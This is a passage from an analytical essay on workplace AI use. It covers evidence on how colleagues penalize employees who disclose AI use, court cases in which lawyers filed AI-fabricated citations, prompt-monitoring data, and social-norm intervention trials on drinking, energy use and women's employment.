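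Atlassian's headline result is that evaluators rated the open colleague as "10x lazier", but a ratio that large can come from a very small starting percentage. If 2% of evaluators called the silent colleague lazy and 20% called the open one lazy, the ratio would be ten, yet 80% would still not have called the open one lazy. The 24-point difference in recommendations is easier to interpret and matters more to a career.

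The reason the colleague gave for using AI made some difference. When her note said that AI had saved time, 43% of evaluators would recommend her, compared with 51% when it said that she had used AI to support the team and the client. Both figures were well below the figure for the colleague whose note did not mention AI.

The evaluators may have wrongly assumed that the silent colleague didn't use AI. Nearly everyone in Atlassian's separate survey used AI at work. In a hypothetical group of 100 colleagues, if 90 use a chatbot for an email like this one and 30 of them mention it, then 60 of the 70 who say nothing used one too. An evaluator who marks down the 30 and gives full credit to the 70 is mostly penalizing people for mentioning it. The participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* underestimated how many people write with chatbots, so they would tend to make this error.

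A misperceived norm could therefore help to sustain a real penalty. The employee is right that her colleagues will judge her more harshly if she discloses her AI use, and they do so partly because they underestimate how many other people use AI. If evaluators learned how common AI use is, the gap might narrow, though perhaps because they thought less of the silent colleagues rather than more of the open ones. Atlassian didn't test this, but it would be easy to do by telling half of the evaluators the true figure before they read the email.

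Silence is also safe only if nobody finds out. In the British study that Setionago describes, people viewed openly disclosed AI use more favourably than secret use when they compared the two directly. An employee who thinks only of her reputation should therefore hide AI use if

chance of discovery × cost of discovery < cost of disclosure.

If a worker loses 24 points by disclosing her AI use, as in Atlassian's experiment, and would lose 60 if found out (an invented figure), hiding it loses her fewer points on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 40%. For a lightly edited summary, the chance is usually well below that. But the calculation leaves out the risk to a client or supervisor who relies on an unchecked figure because he thinks she worked it out herself.

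### Where the penalty fades

In another experiment, Reif and colleagues had 1,718 people play hiring managers and choose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their pick performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it a lot were more likely to pick daily users. In a final experiment with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job involved digital work suited to AI, such as sending personalized emails, and evaluators thought AI users were slightly better suited to it. For manual work such as handwriting notes, the penalty remained among evaluators who did not use AI.

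The kind of task also affected people's judgments in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*. Jim Everett, one of the researchers, explains that using AI for social tasks can make people think you care less about what the task represents. People were far less critical of using it for practical work such as writing code or organizing schedules. Colleagues may therefore judge an employee more harshly if she tells them a chatbot wrote her condolences to a client than if she tells them it wrote her spreadsheet formula.

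In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers at a Chinese technology company review identical code. Those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was greater for women and older workers. At the company, 41% of engineers had adopted AI. Reviewers who had not adopted it rated AI users 0.46 standard deviations lower, while those who had adopted it rated them only 0.02 lower.

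If people who take up AI also take on the opinions of those who did so earlier, the average penalty should shrink as adoption spreads. With a share a of adopters among the reviewers, it would be

(1 − a) × 0.46 + a × 0.02.

This gives 0.28 at 41% adoption, close to the observed overall figure of 0.31, and 0.06 at 90%. But the early adopters may have been enthusiasts who already thought well of AI users. Engineers who start using AI because their boss insists may still think it is for people who can't code.

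A later study at Microsoft fits the optimistic version. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code each. The researchers randomly varied whether each piece was labeled as the work of a junior or senior engineer, and whether it was labeled as written with AI. Nearly all the reviewers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. The AI label had no detectable effect on how competent they thought the author was, and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company. The reviewers did rate the same code lower when it was labeled as a junior's work, so the ratings could pick up bias.

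The engineers might have overlooked the AI label, which was part of a short message accompanying the code. Butler and colleagues did not ask whether they had noticed it. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of the 238 reviews with written feedback where the label said the code's author had used it, and in 7 of the 236 where it said the author had not. Some reviewers therefore noticed the label, but we don't know how many. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and all the participants worked for one company that sells AI coding tools.

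Schilke and Reimann, whose thirteen experiments Butler and colleagues summarize, are less hopeful. They found that people who disclosed AI use lost trust even when they had used it only for proofreading. The penalty was smaller but still present among evaluators who favoured technology, and Schilke and Reimann expect it to persist as AI spreads. The two sides may be measuring different things, since a reviewer can think an engineer competent and still trust her a little less. The difference may also arise because code comes with tests that an analysis or a short story does not have.

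Atlassian attributes the differences to workplace culture. According to its report, in companies that celebrate AI use, the laziness penalty almost disappears and evaluators rate AI users as more efficient than colleagues who don't disclose AI use. Atlassian calls culture "the real fix", but its evidence is correlational. It asked evaluators to describe their own team's norms on a scale from "prohibited" to "celebrated" and compared their answers with their ratings, rather than assigning them to different cultures.

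People in teams that celebrate AI probably use it more, and heavy users were lenient in Reif's experiments. They may also work in technology companies, where Atlassian itself says such cultures are concentrated. An evaluator may also describe her team as enthusiastic about AI because she is. Any of these would produce the same pattern even if celebrating AI had no effect. The comparisons between adopters and other reviewers at the Chinese company, and between Microsoft and everyone else, have the same weakness, because nobody randomly assigned people to use AI and then measured whether they judged its users more kindly.

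### Mistaken fear and well-founded fear

None of these researchers compared what employees who hide AI use expect their own colleagues to think with what those colleagues actually think, so the percentage of concealment that rests on a mistake is unknown. The experiments suggest that an employee is probably right to expect a penalty if her manager rarely uses AI, hardly knows her and is judging a piece of personal writing. If her colleagues all use AI for the same technical work, she is probably wrong or exaggerating the penalty. Well-founded fear seems more common than mistaken fear, since evaluators in Atlassian's sample of ordinary US knowledge workers penalized disclosure heavily. Some employees hide AI use for reasons other than fear, such as the office workers who took professional pride in removing signs of AI.

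Where employees wrongly fear that colleagues will think less of them for using AI, an obvious remedy is to tell them what their colleagues think. Engineers at Microsoft rated their comfort with disclosing AI use for coding at 6.17 out of 7, which might reassure a new recruit from a more suspicious company. The message needs to say that colleagues don't think less of an engineer who used AI, because she can't infer that from a statistic on how many of them use it.

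Where the fear is well-founded, telling employees the truth would backfire. If another company's procurement department learned that its members are 24 points less likely to recommend a colleague who discloses AI use, even the people who had been open might stop disclosing it. The employer would have to change how colleagues judge AI use. It could ask evaluators to assess whether the work is correct, but Almog's evaluators had a financial reason to care about accuracy and penalized AI use anyway. It could also require every report to state whether and how the writer used AI. Employees would then no longer stand out by mentioning it, and evaluators would see how common it is, but employees could still lie to avoid the penalty.

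Almog suggests presenting reliance on AI as a sign of adaptability, building AI more seamlessly into people's work, or making individual choices less visible. Making choices less visible would suit an employer who only wants staff to use AI more, but not one worried about risky AI use, because the people who check the work would also lose sight of those choices. A company could instead let whoever checks a report know how its author used AI, but not whoever decides on promotions. That is hard in a small team. The junior engineer's supervisor needs to know that a chatbot wrote her technical note so that he can check its references, but he is usually also the person who writes her appraisal.

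Removing the penalty would not by itself make the note more accurate. In most of these experiments, evaluators judged identical work or people they knew only from a short description, and nobody measured whether the workers had checked anything or what data they had given the AI. A team that stops thinking of AI users as lazy may hear about more AI use and catch more mistakes. But if the colleagues who used to complain about chatbots were also the ones who objected to pasting in a client's contract, the team may lose a reason to hesitate before doing so.

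## Incident reports and monitoring records

The experiments on disclosure did not measure whether the person using AI had checked its output, but court cases sometimes show this. Chatbots can invent court decisions that look real, and when a lawyer cites one, the judge can order everyone involved to explain in writing who used AI, who knew and who checked. Employers seldom publish that much about their own mistakes, so most well-documented incidents come from legal work.

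### What the rule was, and who knew it

Samsung's 2023 leaks are better known than any of the legal cases, but less is publicly documented about them. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that Samsung's chip division, Device Solution, found three cases in which engineers had put sensitive information into ChatGPT. The requests TweakTown describes were ordinary office tasks: finding errors in a database's source code, optimizing code, and turning a recording of an internal meeting into minutes.

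The ban came after the leak, so the engineers were not breaking it. They may have copied one another, or each may have had the same idea about a new tool. KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* reports that staff in another division, DX, could no longer use chatbots on their computers, tablets and phones at work, or enter company information into them elsewhere. Samsung said the restriction would last until it had a secure way to use AI. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that staff who misused ChatGPT risked losing their jobs.

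In the legal cases, written policies on AI use were in place before the errors occurred. In April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent a bankruptcy judge a letter apologizing for a motion that contained AI-generated errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces most of the letter. The firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules before they got access to generative AI, and the firm tracked who had finished. In the training, lawyers were told to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the policy, and the firm's separate review of citations also missed the errors.

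If the letter is accurate, ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain the error, unless the person used a tool outside the firm's system and had never taken the training. But the letter is the firm's own account, and a firm facing an angry judge has good reason to describe its policies as clear and rigorous, because that makes the error look like an individual's lapse.

Other firms have told judges much the same. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reports that a large American firm had distributed its AI policy in June 2023, about two years before AI errors by one of its lawyers came to light in an Alabama bankruptcy case. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that a lawyer in a New York appeal admitted breaking his firm's rule that lawyers must personally check AI research, and that he could not remember which tool he had used.

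*Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is an English High Court of Justice judgment on two cases of false citations. It lists warnings about AI that the bodies representing and regulating barristers and solicitors had all published between October 2023 and January 2024. In the first case, a pupil barrister (a trainee advocate) had cited five non-existent decisions on behalf of a homeless man. She said she knew AI was not a reliable source and denied having used it. The judges thought she had either invented the cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, but did not decide which.

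In the second case, a client used AI tools for his own legal research, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the submission.

The judges concluded that guidance "on its own is insufficient" to stop the misuse of AI. They were right that guidance did not stop all misuse, but two cases cannot show how much it prevented. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 lawyers who use AI would file a fake citation without guidance, and that guidance cuts this to 5. The court would see only the five who ignored the guidance, not the fifteen who avoided filing a fake citation because of it.

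### What colleagues assumed

*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case, has the fullest account of how unchecked AI output passes from one colleague to the next. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the same client. The lawyers' sworn statements are attached to a sanctions order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

A partner at Ellis George was about to start a trial and had no time to write a brief on a disputed point. He researched it with two AI tools made for lawyers and with Google's Gemini, and on 9 April 2025 emailed an outline with case citations to two lawyers at K&L Gates. He did not mention AI. An associate there wrote the brief from the outline and added cases of his own. He checked only the cases he had added. He had once worked at Ellis George, knew its standards, and believed somebody had already checked the cases in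 the outline.

A K&L Gates partner made general comments on the draft and presumed that a citation check would follow. The Ellis George partner assumed that the people drafting the brief would do the check. In the brief filed on 14 April, about nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

Everyone in this chain wrongly believed that someone else had checked the citations. This was a misperceived descriptive norm, not pluralistic ignorance, because the false belief was about what the others did. The lawyers would presumably all have agreed that somebody must check the citations.

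Written rules did little to help. The Ellis George partner had read the California State Bar's guidance on AI and knew he had to verify his sources. K&L Gates had strict policies and blocked its lawyers from any AI tool they had not been trained to use. The block worked, and none of its lawyers on the case used AI, but a colleague they trusted emailed them AI-generated research. A policy on which tools staff may use does not cover text that somebody else generated, and lawyers at a firm that blocks AI may be less likely to suspect that text they receive is AI-generated.

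Haringey Law Centre, the charity that instructed the pupil barrister in the English case, made a similar assumption. It did not normally check the citations of the barristers it hired, and its staff had not considered that a barrister might cite a case that did not exist. Its chief executive has since told colleagues to check every citation.

### Silence after somebody noticed

In *Lacey*, Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, could not confirm that two citations in a brief were accurate and emailed the lawyers. Within hours, they corrected those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. Their email thanked him for catching mistakes that had been "inadvertently included" but did not mention AI. Wilner learned of the AI use only when he ordered a detailed explanation. He called the affair a "collective debacle", threw out the briefs and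 ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

The English exchange lasted longer. Haringey council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the five cases, and wrote again two weeks later to say that they did not exist. A paralegal at the law centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies and never got them. On 5 March the centre sent the council a reply that the barrister had drafted, which dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors" and did not carry her name. The centre's chief executive had approved the draft on condition that "I" was changed to "we", which presented the barrister's excuse as the centre's position.

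In Delaware, a partner at Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief containing fabricated quotations that a generative AI tool had introduced. After the other side pointed them out, he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He also complained that his opponents should have spoken to him before telling the court, according to the judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026).

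The Richards Layton & Finger attorney knew the firm's AI policy. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the AI tool, which the firm had not approved for general use. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalize the firm, according to *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (Bureau of AI, 2026).

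These lawyers may have kept quiet from embarrassment, from fear of sanctions, or because they had not yet looked closely enough to see how bad the problem was. Their later statements can't show which, because people facing sanctions have good reason to blame their silence on haste. Haste plainly doesn't explain every case. Brinsa describes an American federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on having filed a draft by mistake, when they came from an AI platform. Justice Department investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

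### Whether rule-breaking had become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The design did not allow for damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but hot gas had damaged them on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers judged that amount of damage acceptable, which made slightly worse damage look less alarming the next time. Vaughan argued that they had gradually changed their shared idea of what was normal, without knowingly breaking the rules.

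Applied to AI, the idea is that a team departs from a rule, nothing bad happens, nobody is punished, and after enough repetitions the departure seems normal. An incident demonstrates this only if there were earlier departures, people knew about them, and the standard shifted as a result, so a single bad brief is not enough.

The lawyers in *Lacey* told the court that this had never happened before in any of their cases, so on their account the case fails the test. Sullivan & Cromwell re-read its other filings in the bankruptcy and found clerical mistakes but no more AI errors. The clerical mistakes might mean that its citation review had grown lax, but any large set of legal documents probably contains some.

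The English case comes closer. The same barrister had drafted documents with non-existent cases for the same law centre in another matter. The judge in that matter accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers and did not refer her to the regulator. But this second matter came to light a week after a High Court judge had ordered her to pay costs over the first, so the leniency cannot have encouraged her conduct in the first. There is no sign that her colleagues knew about the fake cases and got used to them.

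In Delaware, the opposing lawyers reported similar citation problems in an earlier brief from the same side. If they were right, unchecked work had gone to the court at least once before without consequences. That fits the start of the process Vaughan described, but it does not show that anybody at the firm had come to see unchecked citations as acceptable. The judge ordered the firm to explain which written AI policies had applied and how it had communicated them to the people involved, and the partner to describe the citation check. Answers to the same questions for a large number of ordinary briefs would be a much better test of whether unchecked citations had become accepted.

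The old habit of trusting a colleague's citations is a simpler and better explanation for the law centre and *Lacey*. It was fairly safe when hardly anybody invented a case by accident, but AI made it dangerous. In Vaughan's account the standard drifts, whereas here people kept to a familiar standard that no longer protected them. Punishing departures would help against drift, but people who don't know that their usual practice has become risky need someone to tell them.

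### What the incidents leave out

In all of these legal cases, an outsider found the errors. When a colleague catches a fake citation before filing, the brief does not become a court case. Incident reports therefore overstate how often colleagues stay silent, by an unknown amount.

Incident counts alone don't show how risky AI use is. Mukunda (2026) notes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that a database of similar cases grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many involve small firms or people representing themselves, who have no colleagues to copy. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were correct, and by then more lawyers were using AI and more judges were looking for its mistakes, so the count could have grown this much even if each filing had become safer.

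### Counting prompts

Monitoring records include days without incidents. Software in the browser or on the company's network can log which AI tool an employee opened, which account she used and what she typed. Unlike a survey, a log doesn't depend on her admitting to an upload. It can also catch individual breaches. Brinsa mentions a Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential files to a public AI platform against policy, and says the department detected the first upload.

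Harmonic Security, which sells software for controlling what staff enter into AI tools, reported in 2025 that 8.5% of prompts contained sensitive data. A prompt is one message to an AI tool, so this is a share of messages, not people, and can't be compared directly with the 48% of AI users in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey who had ever uploaded company information to a public tool.

The two figures can still be checked against each other. If every prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of containing sensitive data, an employee who sent ten would have a 59% chance of having sent such data at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Most regular users send far more than ten, so nearly all of them would have done it. Either a minority of employees send most of the sensitive prompts, or the software counts data as sensitive that employees would not, or many people in the survey forgot or kept quiet.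 The two samples also differ.

If 85 of a company's 1,000 prompts contain client data, they might come from 85 employees who think this is normal or from two who paste client files all day. A manager would want to change what the whole office believes if it were 85 employees, but would want to talk to just the two otherwise. Sehgal and colleagues found a similar gap between how many people used ChatGPT and how often they used it. Most of their participants had used it on a paid study, but only 1% of the studies involved it.

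The software also has to decide what counts as sensitive, and small errors add up because most prompts are harmless. Suppose that 3% of prompts really contain sensitive data, and that the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 6% of the rest. It would report

0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.06 = 8.5%,

and about two-thirds of the flagged prompts would be harmless. These error rates are invented, and Harmonic's software may be much more accurate. But a company that sells protection against leaks has little commercial reason to prefer a narrow definition of a leak, and its customers are probably employers who were already worried. The figure is also from 2025, and both the tools and employers' contracts for them have changed since.

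Monitoring software can also flag sensitive prompts that are not risky. It would flag the procurement officer's supply contract whether she pasted it into her personal account or into the managed workspace, where her company's rule allows it. A useful record has to include the account as well as the text. It will still miss whatever she types into her own phone, and staff who know their employer monitors them have a reason to use theirs.

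Monitoring would not have prevented the incident in *Lacey*. The Ellis George partner used AI to research published court decisions, mostly with tools made for lawyers, so a filter for confidential data would have had little to flag. A log at K&L Gates would have shown no AI use on the brief. The partner did not tell his colleagues he had used AI, and nobody checked the citations. A record of prompts would not have revealed either failure.

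Logs can also show that five people in an office use personal accounts, but not whether those people know the rule, have ever discussed it, or think their colleagues approve. Logs could still test for normalization of deviance better than court cases can, because their entries are dated. An employer could check whether a first unpunished upload in a team is followed by uploads from people who sit nearby, and whether that happens less in teams where a manager commented on the first one. A rise in uploads might only mean that more of the team had started using AI, so the employer would need to compare risky prompts with all prompts. It would also need to ask the team what they believed.

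## Trials that change what people believe about others

Court records and logs show what people did, but nobody in those cases tried to change what anyone believed about a colleague. Testing whether such beliefs cause risky AI use requires giving some people new information about others, then comparing their behavior with that of people who didn't receive it. The closest research so far on AI at work asks people to imagine an office and measures a feeling rather than behavior. Researchers have run better trials on drinking, electricity and women's employment, with mixed results.

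### Regret over a failed report

Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people living in the UK to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis, doesn't know how to approach it, and looks at how others work. In some versions of the story, the employee's colleagues usually ask an AI tool for advice, and in others they usually ask a senior analyst. In further versions, the employee observes their manager instead. The employee then uses either the AI or the analyst, and the client is disappointed with the report. Participants rated their regret on a scale from 1 to 5.

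| What the new employee saw | Regret after using AI | Regret after asking the analyst | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues usually ask the analyst | 4.33 | 3.13 | 1.20 |
| Colleagues usually use AI | 3.82 | 3.10 | 0.72 |
| Manager usually asks the analyst | 4.30 | 3.28 | 1.02 |
| Manager usually uses AI | 4.01 | 3.42 | 0.59 |

When colleagues usually asked the analyst, choosing AI instead raised regret by 1.20 points. When colleagues usually used AI, choosing it raised regret by only 0.72 points, so the norm reduced the extra regret by about 40%. Nearly all of the change was among participants who had used AI. Those who had asked the analyst reported about the same regret whether or not they had gone against their colleagues (3.10 and 3.13). On this evidence, a newcomer to a team that usually uses AI would not feel much worse for asking somebody experienced instead.

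Whether the norm came from the manager or from colleagues made no significant difference. Regret was 0.16 points higher overall when the story featured the manager (p = 0.106), and the AI norm reduced the extra regret by about the same amount in both cases (0.48 points with colleagues, 0.43 with the manager). But each version of the story had only 22 to 36 readers, so each reduction has a margin of error of around half a point, and the study could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers suggest that the manager and the colleagues may have seemed too alike in the story. The manager in the story used AI but never praised anyone for using it, so the procurement manager's public thanks would be a stronger signal than anything these participants read.

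Kornowicz and colleagues built on experiments by Jonathan Bogard and Suzanne Shu, which appear as a chapter of Bogard's *Three Essays on Norms* (2022). Bogard and Shu argued that people who seem to dislike algorithms mostly dislike doing something unusual. When an algorithm was the normal choice, much of the aversion disappeared, and sometimes people preferred the algorithm. Kornowicz and colleagues found that the aversion weakened but did not reverse. In their study, using AI added 0.89 points of regret and breaking the norm only 0.25, whereas Bogard and Shu had found that breaking the norm mattered more. Kornowicz and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments involved medical decisions and sports with money at stake, and sometimes measured regret with a single question.

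A third set of experiments found an effect in the same direction as the other two. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, studied how 1,199 people judged mistakes. According to a poster by Tariq (2024), people judged an algorithm's mistake more harshly than a person's when they read that humans normally made the decision. When they read that algorithms normally made it, this difference shrank, vanished or reversed. How much a norm softens people's judgment of AI seems to depend on the task and the question asked.

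All of these results concern how people feel about a decision, not whether they use AI safely. Kornowicz's participants were given a story in which the choice of tool had already been made, and nobody in the story pasted in a client's data or checked a figure. If people expect less regret from using AI, they may use it more, but not necessarily more safely. They could even become less careful, because fear of regretting a report is one reason to check it. When asked how they would justify themselves to the manager, 55 participants pointed to their coworkers. One wrote "I saw it being used by others I thought it would be ok", and added that they should have asked first.

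### Correcting beliefs about approval

The strongest evidence that correcting a misperceived norm changes behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly make the final decision on whether their wives work. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a trial with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, who met in groups of 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew half of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many in their group agreed, although they could earn money for accurate guesses.

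The researchers then told half of the men the true number for their group. At the end, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the men who had learned the true number chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not. The increase came from the men who had guessed too low, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%. The information made no difference to the others. This pattern is hard to explain unless the men's beliefs about one another had kept some of them from signing up their wives.

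When the researchers phoned the men three to five months later, wives of those who had learned the true number were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (about 16%, compared with 6%) and to have had an interview (about 6%, compared with 1%). They were not significantly more likely to have a job, though the sample was too small to detect a modest change. All these outcomes were reported by the husbands. In a similar trial on AI, employees might promise to use the managed workspace long before they put fewer contracts into personal accounts.

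In a second trial, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of the women that 82% of young married Saudi men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. About 33% of these women chose the mall, compared with 18% of the others. According to company records, about 26% turned up to do the work, compared with 15% of the others.

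The researchers also checked that the men's private answers were sincere. A list experiment in the national survey put support at 80%, almost the same as direct questioning did. An employer who wants to announce what staff privately think about pasting client data would need a similar check, because staff have good reason to give the respectable answer. In another national survey, men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives badly misjudged their views, while men who often discussed it were nearly right, as one would expect if misperceived norms persist because people don't discuss them.

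*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimate but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. People can misjudge their group in different ways on different questions, so if staff are wrong about their colleagues' views on AI in general, an employer can't infer that they are also wrong about their colleagues' views on client data.

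Schroeder and Prentice tested something closer to a training session. First-year students at Princeton watched a seven-minute video of campus drinking scenes and had a 20-minute discussion led by an older student. Some groups learned that students overestimate one another's comfort with drinking, and discussed why. The other groups discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students from the first set of groups reported 3.10 drinks a week, and students from the second set reported 5.05.

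A drop of almost two drinks a week is large for a short conversation, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 143 of the 452 students answered the follow-up, the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the published figures are compatible with anything from almost no difference to nearly four drinks. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis treated each student as independent even though students came to the discussions with the people they lived with, who probably drank together. University officials thought it wrong to leave anyone out, so there was no group without a discussion, and the gap could mean that talking about responsible decisions made students drink more.

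Students in both kinds of group revised their estimate of how comfortable others were with drinking by the same amount, so that revision doesn't explain why the discussions had different effects. Fear of disapproval affected how students responded to the perceived norm if they had discussed responsible decisions, but not if they had learned about the misperception. Schroeder and Prentice conclude that the norm had less influence on students once they knew that not everybody supported it. If that is right, it may help the new buyer in the procurement office just to learn that several of his colleagues have doubts about pasting tenders into ChatGPT, even if he doesn't know the exact percentage.

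Later research on campus drinking is less encouraging. In *Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students*, Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues (2015) reviewed randomized trials that gave students information about their peers' drinking by post, online, face to face, in groups or through a campus campaign. The trials compared these students with others who got nothing, a leaflet or another kind of feedback. The reviewers found only small effects on how much students drank and on binge drinking after four months or more, and judged these too small to matter for policy or practice.

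Supporters of the approach objected that an earlier version of the review included only three marketing campaigns. *New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015), a post on a website about such programmes, also stresses that personal feedback given face to face seemed to help. Both points are fair, but they don't help an employer much, because a campaign of posters and emails is what most companies could afford, and three studies are not much evidence for such campaigns.

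The Saudi men made a single choice in private, soon after learning what their neighbours thought, whereas students drink week after week with friends. That may be why the Saudi effect is large and the campus effect small, although nobody has compared the two directly. Pasting documents into a chatbot is also a habit, one employees fall back on when short of time, so I expect the effect of an office campaign to be closer to the campus one.

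### How an average can pull careful people down

A message about what most people do also reaches people who were already doing better than most. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, tested how these people respond. They read the electricity meters of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, and hung messages on the doors. Each message gave the household's recent consumption, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving energy.

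Households that had used more than the average cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, from 21.47. Those that had used less than the average raised theirs by 0.89 kWh, from 10.38, which Schultz and colleagues call a boomerang effect. Together, the 64 heavy users saved about 78 kWh a day (64 × 1.22) and the 79 light users used about 70 more (79 × 0.89), so the messages saved almost nothing overall.

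For the other half of the homes, the researchers added a smiling face to the message if the household used less energy than average and a sad face if it used more. Light users hardly changed their consumption (it rose by 0.24 kWh, which could be chance), and heavy users cut theirs by 1.72 kWh. Together, these 144 homes saved about 89 kWh a day. The average worked as a descriptive norm that drew both light and heavy users toward it, and the face added an injunctive norm by showing light users that their low consumption was approved of.

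Every household in the study got a message, so there was no untreated group for comparison. Households that use unusually little electricity in one fortnight often use more in the next, which could account for part of the rise among light users. This tendency can't explain why their use rose more without the smiling face than with it. But that gap, 0.65 kWh, is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could have produced it. Over the following three weeks the gap was 0.88 kWh, about twice its standard error. The boomerang effect is plausible, and the smiling face is a promising but unproven remedy.

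People may not notice how their beliefs about others influence them. *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of 810 Californians. Respondents' beliefs about what others did predicted their energy saving better than their other beliefs did, yet they rated others' behavior as the least important reason to save energy. So an employer who runs a campaign about AI norms would learn little by asking staff whether it had influenced them.

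### A message that changed nothing

Dimant, van Kleef and Shalvi (2020), in *Requiem for a Nudge*, tested whether norm messages reduce cheating. They asked 1,200 Americans online to think of a number from one to six, roll a digital die, and report whether the two matched. Participants played 20 rounds and earned ten cents for each match they reported, and nobody could check what number they had thought of. Before playing, most participants read one of four true messages, for example that most earlier players had been honest, or that only a minority had approved of lying. The rest read nothing about other players' honesty.

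Honest players would have reported a match in about 17% of rounds. Players who read no norm message reported one in 45%, which means they lied in about a third of the rounds they lost. Among players who read one of the four messages, the rate ranged from 41% to 47%, depending on the message, and none of these rates differed significantly from the rate without a message. The sample was large enough to rule out all but very small effects.

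In a follow-up experiment to find the reason, 217 other people read the messages and rated how socially acceptable lying in the game was. Their ratings were about the same whichever message they had read, and the same as without one. People already thought lying was unacceptable, so the messages had little to correct. Some participants in the main experiment also misremembered their message in a convenient way, recalling a dishonest majority when they had read about a dishonest minority. Those who failed to recall their message correctly had about a third higher odds of reporting a match. They may have distorted the message to suit themselves, or people who read carelessly may also cheat more.

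Typing a contract into an AI tool on a personal phone resembles this game, because the employer can't see it. Dimant and colleagues think norm messages may work better where others can observe what people do. They leave open whether messages work better where the norm is unclear, as it is more often for AI use in offices than for lying for money.

### What a correction needs

The earlier model, in which a worker pastes client data as long as she believes that fewer than 30% of colleagues disapprove, can show when a correction will work. Suppose her employer tells her the true share and she partly believes it:

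new belief = old belief + w × (true share − old belief),

where w is the weight she gives to the announcement, from 0 (she ignores it) to 1 (she accepts it completely). If she thought that nobody disapproved and the true share is 70%, her new belief is w × 70%. This passes 30% only if w is more than about 0.43. At 0.4 she would believe that 28% disapprove, and go on pasting.

Correcting an employee's belief about what colleagues think reduces risky AI use only if the true norm is safer than the one she believes in. If only 10% of colleagues disapprove of risky use and she had guessed 40%, the correction makes it seem more acceptable to start, and it does more harm the more she trusts it. Correcting beliefs about disclosure can backfire too, because experiments on how colleagues judge AI use suggest that staff who fear a penalty are often right. Employers therefore need to measure opinion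 before they announce it, and be prepared to say nothing.

The message also has to be credible, and credibility is one part of w. The Saudi men had reason to trust the number they saw, because it came from the anonymous answers of the 30 men in the room. An employee who sees the two people nearest her paste documents into AI tools every day has reason to doubt an email about how careful her colleagues are. Staff who suspect that the survey was not anonymous will also doubt the email.

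The other part of w is whether the message concerns people whose opinion matters to her. *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) compared signs asking hotel guests to reuse their towels. Signs saying what most guests did worked better than the usual appeal to protect the environment, and they worked best when they described guests in the setting closest to the reader's own. A close group is not always necessary, since the Saudi women responded to a national survey of men they had never met. But those women wanted to know what society would think of them, while the procurement officer mostly needs to know about her own team and manager. She would probably learn little about either from a software vendor's figure for office workers in four countries.

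### Telling staff that most people break the rules

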